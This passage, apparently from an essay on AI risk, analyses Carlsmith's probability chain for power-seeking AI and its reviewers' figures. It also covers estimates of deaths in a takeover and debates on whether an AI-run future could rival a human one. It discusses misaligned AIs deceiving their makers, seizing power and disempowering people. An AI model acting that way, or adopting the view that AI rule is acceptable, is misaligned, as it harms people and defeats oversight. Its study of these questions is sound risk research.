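The 40% in the fifth row is Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that AIs will disempower humanity if misaligned AIs have already caused a trillion dollars of damage. His estimate of the overall chance of disempowerment is 5.4%, the running product in that row. The 5.4% is his probability claim, and the 95% in the row below is his badness claim.

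Carlsmith's reasons for the first five figures are all about what will happen. He gives the premise about incentives only 80% because collections of specialised systems might do the work without any of them planning strategically. On alignment, he thinks it would be very hard to build an AI that would never seek power in any situation. But an AI only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and testing should reveal many problems before release. He expects some developers to be careless and to put pressure on the rest, but he also thinks the world might respond effectively after a very damaging failure. He says he hadn't thought very much about the last premise.

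The 95% is the chance that the loss would be big enough to count as a catastrophe, not the share of the future's value that would be lost. Carlsmith defines a catastrophe as a drastic reduction in the value of the futures open to civilisation. A reader who is certain that an AI-run future would be worth half as much as a human-led one (*v* = 0.5) could answer 100% or 0%, depending on whether losing half counts as drastic. Carlsmith also invites readers to substitute their own definition of catastrophe, so two people who give the same figure may not mean the same thing. He notes that the chance of permanent disempowerment is less ambiguous. Because the premise concerns the long-run future, someone could give it a low figure and still expect a takeover to kill everyone now alive.

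The chain leaves out some takeovers. In the earlier scenario, a parliament tries to take back the electricity supply and finds that it can't. The AIs did no great damage on the way to power, so the fourth premise would exclude this case unless a reader interpreted "great damage" broadly. Sienicki and Sienicki give gradual disempowerment without a civilisation-scale disaster its own probability branch so that it is still counted. Carlsmith says the product of his probabilities is a lower bound, and he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit all six premises.

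An appendix to his report restates the argument in three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. The total has hardly changed, but the final premise now combines the two claims again. It is that misaligned AIs will disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe. One reader might give that a low probability because they think AIs would fail to take over, and another because they think AIs would rule well.

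### Nearly all the reviewers' disagreement is about probability

Twelve people, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, published reviews of the report with their own figures, and nine of them gave a figure for every premise. The second column below shows the chance of disempowerment implied by each reviewer's first five figures, calculated by multiplying them together. The last column shows the total that the reviewer stated. One of the nine was Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose full answers appear with Carlsmith's replies in Aschenbrenner (2021), *Alignment report reviewer questions*.

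| Reviewer | Implied chance of disempowerment | Last premise | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 44% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 32% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 13% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 9% | 98% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 4.4% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 3.2% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 1.0% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.5% | 75% | 0.4% |
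| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The highest figure for the last premise is about twice the lowest. The highest implied chance of disempowerment is about two million times the lowest. Without Thorstad, it is still about 80 times the lowest. These reviewers disagree far more about whether AIs will take over than about whether that would be a catastrophe. They may agree on the last premise partly because they read Carlsmith's figure first. Aschenbrenner, for example, writes for two of the earlier premises that he will "accept" Carlsmith's number.

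Thorstad and Aschenbrenner both arrive at very low totals, but they differ on how likely a takeover is to be an existential catastrophe. If AIs permanently disempowered humanity in the way the first five premises describe, the chance is 98% on Thorstad's figures and 50% on Aschenbrenner's. Thorstad's total is low because he gives alignment difficulty 0.1% and the step from great damage to disempowerment 0.5%. Aschenbrenner accepts Carlsmith's 40% on alignment difficulty and assigns lower probabilities to other premises.

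One of those reductions is to the fifth premise, which Aschenbrenner puts at 20% instead of 40%. He expects other AIs and rival powers to keep a misaligned AI in check, much as competition restrains China and Amazon, neither of which he considers well aligned with humanity's interests. He adds that if an AI began to cause havoc, the US Navy could intercept shipments of computer chips and missiles could destroy its data centres. Carlsmith replied that competition among AIs need not protect humans, since chimpanzees are at our mercy even though people constantly check one another's power and no single person rules the world.

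Aschenbrenner gave the last premise 50% for two reasons. He thought people would fight hard against an AI with terrible goals, so one that did take over would probably be only subtly misaligned. He also thought its values might turn out to be better than ours. Carlsmith disagreed with both, and replied to the first that people would usually lose control because they couldn't stop the AIs, not because they didn't mind.

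Aschenbrenner's figures for the last two premises also overlap. He notes that his 20% for the fifth premise mostly counts only catastrophic disempowerment, so it already excludes many of the harmless cases. His 50% for the last premise then removes half of what remains. If the 20% covered only catastrophic cases, the last figure should have been close to 100% and his total about 1%, not 0.5%. If he had counted every kind of disempowerment, the fifth figure would have been higher and the last one lower. Aschenbrenner noticed the difficulty and wrote that his views had stopped fitting Carlsmith's framework very well. Anyone who reads his 20% as the probability of losing control, harmful or not, will underestimate how likely he thinks that is.

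### Thorstad's case against power-seeking

In the 2026 paper, Thorstad returns to Carlsmith's argument and lists several ways to resist it, including denying the last premise. One reason to deny it, besides those given earlier, is that our descendants might suffer, in which case losing them might not be bad. Thorstad doesn't defend any of these reasons. He argues instead that nobody has given a good enough reason to expect AIs to seek that much power.

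The usual reason for expecting AI agents to seek power is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all tend to seek it. Thorstad says this combines claims that need separate arguments. Power may help most agents get what they want, but it doesn't follow that most will pursue it, because they also care about other things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. And even agents that do pursue power might not pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently, just as most people want to be paid but hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

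A defender of Carlsmith can answer that misaligned AIs would lack these scruples. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. The argument requires AIs that give human disempowerment far too little weight, or that care about something else so much that it outweighs everything. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, and it refused on moral grounds. He concludes that systems trained on a vast range of human writing are much less likely to misunderstand their instructions in this way.

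The GPT-4o exchange is good evidence that a language model can recognise a monstrous plan, but weaker evidence about what an AI would do if it could carry one out, because a system can know the right answer and still not act on it. Thorstad himself mentions that an AI with bad goals would have reason to hide them. He has a stronger case when he asks for an argument that misalignment will be severe, since much of the evidence for misalignment comes from very simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Some researchers have tried to settle the question with theorems. Thorstad examines a well-known 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which is meant to show that keeping options open is useful for most of the goals an agent could have. He argues that this doesn't establish that AIs would seek power on a catastrophic scale.

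If his argument is right, Carlsmith's third and fourth premises lose much of their support and the chance of takeover falls. But the argument gives someone who already expects a takeover no reason to worry less, which is consistent with the 98% in his earlier review.

### The superforecasters' 40%

The forecasting company Good Judgment put the same six premises to superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Open Philanthropy, the funder that employed Carlsmith, paid for the exercise. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters read the report and answered alone. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where others joined them, and everyone could revise their answers until May 2023. The figures below are the medians of the final answers.

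| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's figure divided by theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic AIs possible | 65% | 80% | 0.8 |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 0.7 |
| Great damage | 65% | 25% | 2.6 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 |
| Product of all six | 5.1% | 0.2% | 25 |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the last three much lower ones. Carlsmith's product is about 25 times theirs. The last premise contributes a factor of about 2.4 and the other five together a factor of about 10, so on a logarithmic scale the last premise explains just over a quarter of the gap. If the superforecasters had given it 95%, as he did, their product would have risen to only 0.5%, still about a tenth of his. Most of the gap comes from their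 view that AIs which had done a trillion dollars of damage would very probably go no further.

Still, 40% is surprisingly low for the last premise, on which the forecasters were deeply split. When the 21 forecasters answered alone, the median was 76.5%, but nine gave 95% or more, eight gave 20% or less, and only four were in between. Six of the ten forecasters whom Good Judgment had classed as AI experts gave 20% or less, compared with two of the eleven non-experts.

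At least some of the low answers look like misreadings. One forecaster gave the last premise 10% but put the chance of all six premises being true at 15%. That is impossible, because the total could be no higher than 10% even if the first five were certain. Another gave the last premise 6% and the total 5%, although their first five figures multiply to about 0.1%. Both sets of answers make sense if the forecasters thought the last question asked for the overall chance of an existential catastrophe. In that case, they gave low figures because they doubted a takeover would happen, and multiplying those figures into the chain counts the same doubt twice. Carlsmith's earlier reviewers may have had the same trouble, since the published summary of their figures marks one anonymous computer scientist's answer, far below 0.1%, as a possible misinterpretation.

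Misreading probably doesn't explain all of it. Two forecasters who gave the last premise 20% stated totals that match the product of their six figures, so they at least used the premise as Carlsmith intended. Their 20% could reflect a factual guess, such as that AIs in power would let people flourish, or a value judgement, such as that a civilisation of happy AIs would be as good as a human one.

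Carlsmith responded that the last premise seems to be largely a matter of philosophy and ethics, which made him even less inclined to defer to the superforecasters on it. That is reasonable for the value judgement, because a good record of predicting elections and wars doesn't make someone an authority on whether humans should matter more than AIs. But part of the premise is factual, since how bad AI rule would be depends on what the AIs do. Forecasters may be able to help with that part, although their records come from much shorter-term questions.

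Another option is to ask about events that people could observe. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute report on a 2023 project with 11 AI sceptics and 11 people more worried about AI, describes bad outcomes in terms such as falls in population, very low self-reported well-being and extinction. Forecasters can estimate the chance of such events without settling what makes a future valuable. However, none of these descriptions covers a future in which humanity is permanently powerless but numerous and content, so forecasters would need a separate question about that outcome.

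### Does a long chain make the total too low?

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also reviewed Carlsmith's report. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he agreed that the risk is at least 5% but thought it was much higher. He gave 85% to strategic AIs being possible by 2070, 95% to alignment being difficult and 95% to catastrophe following from those two, which multiply to about 77%. He also worried that breaking an argument into many stages makes its conclusion look less likely than it is, a problem often called the multiple-stage fallacy.

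Splitting a risk estimate into premises can make it too low, most simply because people dislike giving very high probabilities. Someone who never goes above 90% will give a six-premise argument at most 53% (0.9 multiplied by itself six times), and a ten-premise argument at most 35%, however good the evidence. People may also fail to treat the earlier premises as true when they judge the later ones. If AIs had already done a trillion dollars of damage, that would be strong evidence that they were hard to control and that governments were coping badly. A forecaster who judges the next premise with today's world in mind will give too low a figure. Finally, the conclusion may be true even if one of the premises is false, as when AIs take power without doing great damage first.

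Lifland, one of the reviewers in the table above, added that it matters whether the premises lead to a bad outcome or a good one. Carlsmith lists what must happen for things to go badly, so humanity avoids that outcome if any one of those things doesn't happen. One could instead list what must happen for things to go well, including reaching a state in which nobody deploys an AI that could disempower everyone. That condition might be hard to meet when many companies and governments can build such AIs, and people who start from the bad outcome may underweight it. Carlsmith agreed that humanity needs to reach such a state, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too many other questions.

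In his report, Carlsmith accepts that a long chain of premises could bias the estimate, but replies that some outcomes do need many things to happen, and that using fewer premises can hide this. Partly to check for bias, he also tried a three-premise version and versions in which he estimated the chance that each step would *not* happen. All gave about the same answer, but he doubted that this proved much, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

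The other figures are mixed evidence for the objection. Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44%, which is lower than his stated total of 65%, as the objection would predict. The superforecasters' final medians also seem to fit, since they multiply to 0.2% and the median direct estimate was 1%. But their first-round medians multiply to 0.9%, which is higher than the median total of 0.3%.

The product of the medians doesn't have to equal the median total. Suppose three people answer two questions with 100% and 20%, 20% and 100%, and 20% and 20%. The median answer to each question is 20%, and 20% of 20% is 4%. But the three people's own totals are 20%, 20% and 4%, so their median total is 20%. This can happen even if all three reason perfectly, so the gap between 0.2% and 1% doesn't show that the chain misled anyone. The gap does mean that the factor of 25 applies only to the products. Carlsmith's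 product is about five times the superforecasters' direct estimate of 1%, and there is no way to tell how much of that smaller gap comes from the last premise.

If long chains of premises do bias the final estimate downwards, the bias in Carlsmith's case mainly affects the probability of takeover, because five of his six premises lead up to disempowerment and only one is about whether it would be a catastrophe. An optimist could create the opposite imbalance by splitting the last premise into five, saying that a takeover is a catastrophe only if the AIs that take over have bad values, their values never improve, no other AIs restrain them, and so on. Modest doubts about each condition would then make AI rule look fairly harmless.

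### Using the old figures now

These estimates are now several years old, and some parts are more out of date than others. When Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, he must have come to think that a takeover was more likely, whether through these premises or in some other way. A change of mind about how bad disempowerment would be can't explain the increase, because raising the last premise from 95% to 100% would have brought his product only to 5.4%. After the superforecasters reported, he said he had moved somewhat toward their estimates, but not far, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much.

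Progress in AI affects the first premise most directly. A reader who now treats that premise as certain, and changes nothing else, can divide each overall estimate by the probability its author gave the premise. Carlsmith's 5.1% becomes 7.9%, and Aschenbrenner's 0.5% becomes 2.1%. The philosopher David Wallace gave the first premise only 10% and the last no figure, and his estimate of the chance of disempowerment rises from 1.7% to 17%. Thorstad's total hardly changes and remains below one in three million, because he had little doubt that such AIs could be built.

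## Estimating how bad a takeover would be

The last premise in Carlsmith's chain treats badness as a yes-or-no question of whether permanent disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Anyone comparing policies also needs to know how much would be lost. That loss has at least three parts: the deaths, what the survivors lose, and how much less the long-run future is worth. We have to estimate each part on the assumption that takeover has happened, so that doubts about its probability don't also lower our estimate of how bad it would be.

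### How many people would die

In Redwood Research's notes on fatalities, Greenblatt guesses that if AI took over, about half of the people alive at the time would die, in expectation, and that the chance of literal extinction would be about 25%. "In expectation" means averaged over the possible outcomes, so an even chance of everyone dying or nobody dying would also come to half.

Both figures depend on how their terms are defined. "Takeover" means that misaligned AIs seize effectively all power by some means other than trading with humans and largely keeping their side of the deals, so the figures exclude the peaceful handover that Barnett approves of. "Death" includes changing a person's mind without consent in a way that is as bad as dying or that creates a very different person, such as rewiring everyone to adore the AI. It doesn't include copying someone's mind into a computer with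 their consent. "Extinction" means that the takeover causes the death of every human within 300 years, though Greenblatt expects most of the deaths to come in the first few years.

AIs with all the power would probably expand industry enormously, and could kill everyone as a by-product, for example by boiling the oceans or taking the planet apart for materials. Sparing humanity would probably delay the expansion by less than a month. Greenblatt puts the resulting loss at well under a billionth of the resources that their civilisation will eventually draw from many galaxies. An AI that cared about people even very slightly would have enough reason to accept that loss, although it might move them into a shelter and boil the oceans anyway.

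Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least this slight motive. They might care a little about humans for their own sake, or expect to meet aliens who would reward them for having kept humans alive. But he gives a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. The AIs might be too impatient to accept any delay, be racing one another for resources, or never get round to it, since organisations are bad at doing small favours unrelated to their main business. That leaves about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a slight motive exists and is enough. The chance that the AIs care a good deal about humans raises this slightly.

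People could also die because killing them helps the AIs take or keep power, or because the AIs want them dead. A slight concern for humans would do little to prevent either.

| Cause of death | Chance that it causes extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | Brings expected deaths from this cause to about 30% of people |
| AIs want people dead | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including the cases of extinction |
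| Winning or keeping power | 5%, if expansion has not caused extinction | About 25% of people in expectation, on the same condition |
| All causes | About 25% | About 35% of people, if there is no extinction |

The overall figure follows from the last row. Extinction contributes 25 percentage points, and the remaining 75% of cases contribute another 26 (0.75 × 35%), for a total of about half.

The resource estimate is the firmest part of this, because it depends mainly on how much larger the reachable universe is than the Earth. The 85% is much closer to a hunch, and Greenblatt ran out of time to discuss the reasons for it. One reader replied under the notes that the chance of AIs having even a slight motive is no more than 10–15%. The reader argued that an AI would care about humans in a way they would recognise only if alignment had gone rather well, in which case the AI wouldn't have taken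 over. Replacing the 85% with the reader's figure raises the chance that nothing protects people from the expansion from about 30% to roughly 90%.

Another objection is that a billionth of an enormous future is still a lot. If the AI has to give up one galaxy out of a billion to spare the Earth, it loses something like a hundred billion stars. A slight preference for human survival outweighs that loss only if the AI has little use for one more galaxy.

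Other estimates are similar to Greenblatt's or higher. A comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, an earlier forum post, put the chance that a takeover kills billions nearer to 50% than to 99%. Greenblatt's "half" is the expected share of people killed, so the similarity between the two figures is partly a coincidence. Another forum user estimated that expected share at about 89%, partly because a misaligned AI might not weigh trade-offs as sensibly as Greenblatt assumes.

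Greenblatt says that moving from 25% to 90% expected deaths shouldn't change what most people do about AI, because humanity would lose control of the future in either case. That is reasonable for someone who cares mainly about the long run, but for someone who counts only people alive now, the badness of a takeover rises from 25 to 90, before counting any harm to the survivors.

### What the survivors would lose

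Let *d* be the expected share of people who die, and let *f* be the fraction of the value of their remaining lives that survivors lose. Then:

harm to people alive now = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *f*

On a scale where everyone dying counts as a harm of 1, a takeover that kills half of humanity has a harm of 0.55 if the survivors lose a tenth of the value of their lives, and 0.9 if they lose four-fifths. The harm can exceed 1, because some fates are worse than death.

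Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment, which would give very different values of *f*. People who are incapacitated can't get food and shelter, form relationships or build a meaningful life, so they lose nearly everything. People who are only disenfranchised may lose much less. In one of Bales's scenarios, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AIs take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation in which humans have no say. The AIs might leave the Earth alone because they care a little about people, or because humanity has weapons that make the planet not worth fighting over.

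Which kind is more likely depends partly on how far-reaching the AIs' goals are and how capable the AIs are. An AI that wants only to give good advice on a share trade in the next minute has little reason to run civilisation. An AI that wants as much money as possible, for ever, might see even minor human interference as a threat and suppress it. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which AIs are strong enough to control people but weak enough to need their labour or fear their resistance. More powerful AIs would have little reason to give people orders, but they could still ruin human lives by taking the land and energy people depend on.

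Bales mostly leaves open how bad each kind of disempowerment would be, and observes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it. How bad it would be to lose the galaxy depends partly on whether the AIs build something morally desirable there. It also depends on whether we are always morally required to do more. If we are, leaving most of the galaxy's resources out of a good project would be a serious failure even if everyone on Earth were content. Both considerations affect the long-run part of the score but have little effect on *f*.

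Domination, or illegitimate power over people, is the hardest kind of harm to estimate, because people can be dominated without anything visibly going wrong. The philosopher Philip Pettit compares a dominated person to a horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes. The horse isn't free, because the rider could pull on the reins at any moment. Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applies this idea to AI and concludes that even a friendly superintelligence would make us unfree. It might always ask what we want and act on the answer, but we would lack the final check that citizens have on a government, which is the power to overthrow it.

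Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God, whom many philosophers conceive of as far more powerful than we are and beyond our control. If nobody should want a friendly superintelligence to exist because it would dominate us, then nobody should want God to exist either. Some people would accept that conclusion, so the comparison won't persuade everyone.

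Luck also compares two futures in which new technology makes humanity decadent and afraid, and humans decide to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten their luxury. In one, the friendly AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or enslaves all other sentient life. In the other, the AI stops the attack. The second future is clearly better, although the AI in it dominates humanity. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have while something can still stop us for the right reasons, and points out that most people already accept parents having this kind of power over their children.

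The example shows that domination can prevent something worse, but it is a favourable case, since the humans in it lose nothing until they set out to commit an atrocity. It is also stronger support for having some check on humanity than for having one that nobody can ever remove. Luck doesn't claim that building such an AI would be good, or that a friendly AI would interfere only for the right reasons.

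Luck and Bales are also writing about different AIs. Bales assumes AIs with no concern for human flourishing, while Luck assumes a friendly one. Someone who accepts Luck's argument can set *f* close to zero for survivors who live under a benevolent ruler, but has no reason to do so for survivors of the kind of takeover Greenblatt describes.

### Barnett's three moral views

The remaining part of the estimate is the relative value *v*, the worth of an AI-run future compared with a human-led one. In 2024, Barnett assessed how much AI alignment matters under each of three moral views.

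The first is total utilitarianism, which gives humans no special weight. Barnett begins with a simple argument that alignment hardly matters on this view. AIs will probably get what they want whether or not they are aligned, so a total utilitarian has no obvious reason to prefer AIs that want what humans want.

The argument fails if unaligned AIs are less likely to be conscious, because the future might then contain no one to enjoy it. Barnett doubts that they are less likely. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips could feel satisfaction when it made one, much as a person can take pleasure in a luxury watch. Consciousness may also have evolved more than once, since humans and octopuses are both widely thought to be conscious and their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Many theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes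 information, and a machine could process information in the same way. In global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when it is available to the whole mind at once. Barnett adds that aligned and unaligned AIs would be trained in similar ways, so anything that made one kind conscious would probably make the other conscious too.

In the discussion that followed, another participant argued that the octopus is weaker evidence than it seems. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain, and pleasure and pain may have evolved to let it do both at once. Today's AI systems mostly learn during training, when a separate process adjusts them without ever giving them their score as something they could feel. The participant gave about a 20% chance that something like this is right, but called the number very made-up.

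Doubt about whether unaligned AIs would be conscious lowers *v*, but not necessarily below 1. Barnett argues that AIs might also get more worthwhile experience out of the same matter and energy. Suppose they are only 70% likely to be conscious. If a conscious AI civilisation would be worth 1.5 times as much as a human one, *v* is 1.05 (0.7 × 1.5). If it would be worth half as much as a human one, *v* is 0.35. So we can learn little about *v* from the chance of consciousness until we also know what conscious AIs would do.

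The other way the simple argument could fail is that some humans want to fill the universe with happy beings, so AIs that shared human preferences might do it, while unaligned AIs might not. Barnett finds this more plausible but still weak. Few people are total utilitarians. The most common reason humans create conscious beings is to use them, as when farmers breed animals for meat. Most people would also rather leave wild habitats alone, whereas AIs with no attachment to nature might build data centres there and fill them with conscious minds. And unaligned AIs trained on human writing would pick up many human moral ideas, so they might be more utilitarian than people. Barnett concludes that aligning AI could be good or bad on this view and is plausibly about neutral, which amounts to putting *v* around 1.

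The second view is that the human species matters in itself, apart from the people who belong to it. On this view alignment is clearly valuable, because humans badly want to survive and AIs that shared their preferences would protect them. Barnett rejects the view because it favours one species and rules out in advance the possibility that an AI civilisation could be equally good.

The third view counts people who are alive now or will be within roughly the next century. Alignment is clearly valuable here too, because a hostile takeover could kill them. Barnett agrees that this would be a tragedy, but thinks it wouldn't be far worse than billions of living people dying of old age over several decades, which will happen anyway. This comparison lowers the score by changing the baseline. An earlier death is still worse, because a child killed in a takeover loses the many years they would have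 lived before dying of old age.

### What the resources would be used for

Greenblatt replied that Barnett's analysis of total utilitarianism mostly missed the point. Barnett had looked at what people and AIs ordinarily want, and at the minds that an economy might create while satisfying those wants. Greenblatt expects nearly all the value in the future to come from beings who deliberately try to create it, since a computer designed to run the best possible lives would hold far more value than one that does accounts and happens to be conscious.

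If that is right, it matters little that most people aren't utilitarians. Suppose that people who think carefully about ethics and want to do as much good as they can own a tenth of human wealth, while everyone else competes for status. The status-seekers might bid up the price of the finest land on Earth or the best-looking stars and have little interest in raw computing power. The altruists could then buy most of the computing power cheaply, so a human-led future could be very good even if nine-tenths of its wealth was spent on status.

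Barnett objected that happiness is equally valuable whatever the motive behind it. An AI that gives itself an intensely good experience for selfish reasons adds as much value as an altruist who gives that experience to someone else. Greenblatt agreed that selfish pleasure counts but thought it would be rare, because beings who only please themselves have no reason to create trillions of others. There are about ten billion humans, so their own enjoyment would be tiny compared with what a galaxy could support. Barnett answered that the small number of humans might be a reason to prefer a large population of AIs.

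Even two civilisations that both want to create good experiences could disagree about which experiences are good. Greenblatt thinks one might easily get 100 times less value from the same computing power, as judged by the other. Suppose humans devote a tenth of their resources to the experiences they consider best, while unaligned AIs devote all of theirs to experiences worth a hundredth as much by human standards. Then *v* is 0.1 (0.01 ÷ 0.1), even though the AIs devote ten times as large a share of their resources to creating good experiences. In another exchange with Barnett, Greenblatt guessed that AIs which had seized control would achieve 10–30% of the value of a human-led future, and that aliens would achieve 50–90% because evolution would have put them in a position more like ours. Barnett found this bizarre, because AIs learn from human data and aliens don't.

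Several of Barnett's arguments could also support the opposite conclusion, as the participant who questioned the octopus example pointed out. AIs may lack the human intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism, but they may also lack the ones that support it. They may care more or less than humans do about having descendants. Some humans are utilitarians, and we know of no unaligned superintelligence that is. That is some reason to favor humans, though Barnett is right that it is a modest basis for enormous decisions.

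Part of this disagreement was about which AIs they had in mind. Barnett used "unaligned" to mean the AIs we would get by default, without a large research effort on alignment. He assumed that companies would keep training them to be helpful and acceptable to customers. The other participant replied that this sounded like fairly successful alignment. A value of *v* near 1 is much easier to defend for those AIs than for ones that have deceived their makers and taken over the world.

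### Is value fragile?

Yudkowsky's thought experiment about boredom, and Grace's reply that trained systems seldom leave out the nose when they generate faces, concern an AI that gets human values slightly wrong. Carlsmith has since tried to state the underlying idea more exactly as *value fragility*, the claim that if two agents have slightly different values, a future optimised very intensely for one agent's values will be worth little by the other's.

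According to the argument for fragility, people with similar values make the same ordinary choices but different choices in extreme cases. Average utilitarians think the best world is the one with the highest average wellbeing. They and total utilitarians would both want to cure malaria. But with a galaxy to fill, a total utilitarian would create as much happiness as possible, while an average utilitarian might create a few ecstatic people and leave the rest empty. By the total utilitarian's standard, the second outcome would lose nearly all the value the galaxy could have held. A powerful AI would search through far more options than any human could, so it would be more likely to find options that we would judge differently from it.

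The value of a future also depends on how its parts combine. Suppose a good future has ten parts, such as happiness, freedom and variety, and an AI gets each of them 90% right. If the parts add up, the result is worth 90% of the ideal. If they multiply, so that each is worth little without the others, the result is worth about 35% (0.9 to the tenth power). If the AI instead leaves out one part and gets the other nine right, the future is worth 90% of the ideal when the parts add up and nothing when they multiply. Grace's reply is therefore a stronger answer to a missing value than to many slightly wrong ones.

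Having many AIs in charge instead of one wouldn't obviously make a takeover less bad. If each AI uses its share of the universe to make a different thing of little value, such as paperclips or staples, the universe is still filled with things of little value. Carlsmith notes that people often feel a balance of power would produce a healthier outcome, but he hasn't found a convincing account of how.

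The case against fragility is that AIs might not pursue their goals that hard, and that those goals might not be so simple. An AI trained to be helpful, harmless and honest might end up with slightly odd versions of all three and still behave decently in most situations. It might care about many things, or obey rules about how to treat people, instead of maximising one quantity. Or it might get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources and have only a weak interest in the galaxies. Carlsmith thinks the paperclip example makes fragility look more plausible than it should, because paperclips are more than slightly different from what humans value.

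Fragility could also apply to the long-run future but not to living people. An AI that cared even slightly about humans might keep everyone comfortable while *v* stayed close to zero.

But the argument applies to humans too. People's values differ, so if small differences ruin a future, one run by other people could be nearly worthless by any one person's standards. To get a low *v* from fragility, we also have to believe that humans would come to agree with one another if they thought for long enough, and that AIs wouldn't reach the same views. Greenblatt expects thoughtful humans to converge to a large extent. Barnett thinks claims like this describe what people wish humanity were like and have little to do with how humans behave. Neither has much evidence about what people would value after thousands of years of reflection, and this may be the hardest part of *v* to estimate.

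### Compared with what?

Since *v* is a ratio, it also depends on what we compare the AI-run future with. Suppose the best future humanity could achieve is worth 100 and a particular AI-run future is worth 10. These values are invented, as are the others in the table.

| Comparison | Its value | *v* for the AI-run future | Share lost in a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ideal future | 100 | 0.1 | 90% |
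| The likely human-led future | 40 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Rule by a few humans | 8 | 1.25 | None; the takeover gains 25% |

The AIs are the same in every row. Someone can make takeover look terrible by comparing it with utopia, or harmless by comparing it with a tyranny.

To estimate the expected harm of a takeover, we have to compare it with the future we would expect without one. That future is an average over everything humans might do with their power, from very good to very bad, including studying AI minds and then deliberately creating successors worth handing the future to. In the discussion of Barnett's analysis, one reader said this last possibility gives even a total utilitarian a reason to support alignment, since people can give up control later but probably can't get it back. Barnett replied that keeping the option open is valuable only if humans are likely to choose well.

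The average also has to include rule by a few humans. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that solving alignment makes this outcome easier to bring about. A misaligned AI that is more capable than humans in nearly every way might take power for itself, whereas an aligned one would do what its operators wanted, and they might want to rule. They could take control in secret, manipulate people into accepting them as leaders or set up a totalitarian dictatorship. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that anyone could be trusted with so much power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that a race between countries could have a similar result. The first state to build superintelligence might come to dominate all the others, and if it then lost control of the AI, the AI would take its place.

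These dangers lower the value of the likely human-led future, which makes a takeover look less bad by comparison. But they don't justify comparing a takeover only with the dictatorship, unless preventing a takeover would make dictatorship nearly certain.

The baseline matters even in Barnett's own figures. In the exchange about aliens, he scored four futures by his own values, which give a lot of weight to living people and their communities. He gave aligned AIs 100% if built tomorrow and 50% if built in a hundred years, because by then most of the people and much of the culture he cares about would be gone. He gave unaligned AIs 15% and 25% for the same dates. The ratio of unaligned to aligned is then 0.15 for tomorrow and 0.5 for a century from now. Barnett said he hadn't thought much about the exact numbers. Still, the lower ratio falls within Greenblatt's 10–30%, so someone who puts *v*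 near 1 for a total utilitarian can also believe that unaligned AI would destroy most of what he himself values.

### One takeover, three scores

Suppose misaligned AIs seize power and half of humanity dies as a result. The survivors live comfortably on Earth but have no say in what happens, and they lose a tenth of the value of their remaining lives. The AIs spread through the galaxy and build a civilisation worth a quarter as much as the likely human-led future (*v* = 0.25). Humanity has a 20% chance of dying out some centuries later, when the AIs need the Earth for something else.

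The table scores this takeover from 0 to 100 under each view Barnett considered. For simplicity, the second view counts only whether the species survives, and the third counts only people alive at the time of the takeover.

| Moral view | What it counts | Calculation | Badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | All wellbeing in the long-run future | 1 − 0.25 | 75 |
| Preserving the human species | Whether the species survives | 20% chance of extinction | 20 |
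| People alive now | Deaths and survivors' losses | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 | 55 |

Different assumptions would change different scores. If the AIs' civilisation were as valuable as a human one, the 75 would fall to 0 and the other two scores would stay the same. If the AIs killed the survivors, the 20 and the 55 would both rise to 100, but the 75 would hardly move, because a few billion lives are a tiny part of the long-run total. If we agreed with Sparrow about freedom and decided that the survivors' lives had lost half their value, only the 55 would change, rising to 75.

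That would make two of the scores equal, but they would still measure different things. A total utilitarian's 75 is three-quarters of a future that might contain trillions of lives, while the other 75 is three-quarters of what eight billion people have left. Someone who is unsure which view is right has to decide how much a point on one scale is worth on the other before averaging the scores.

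## How the chance of takeover and its badness depend on each other

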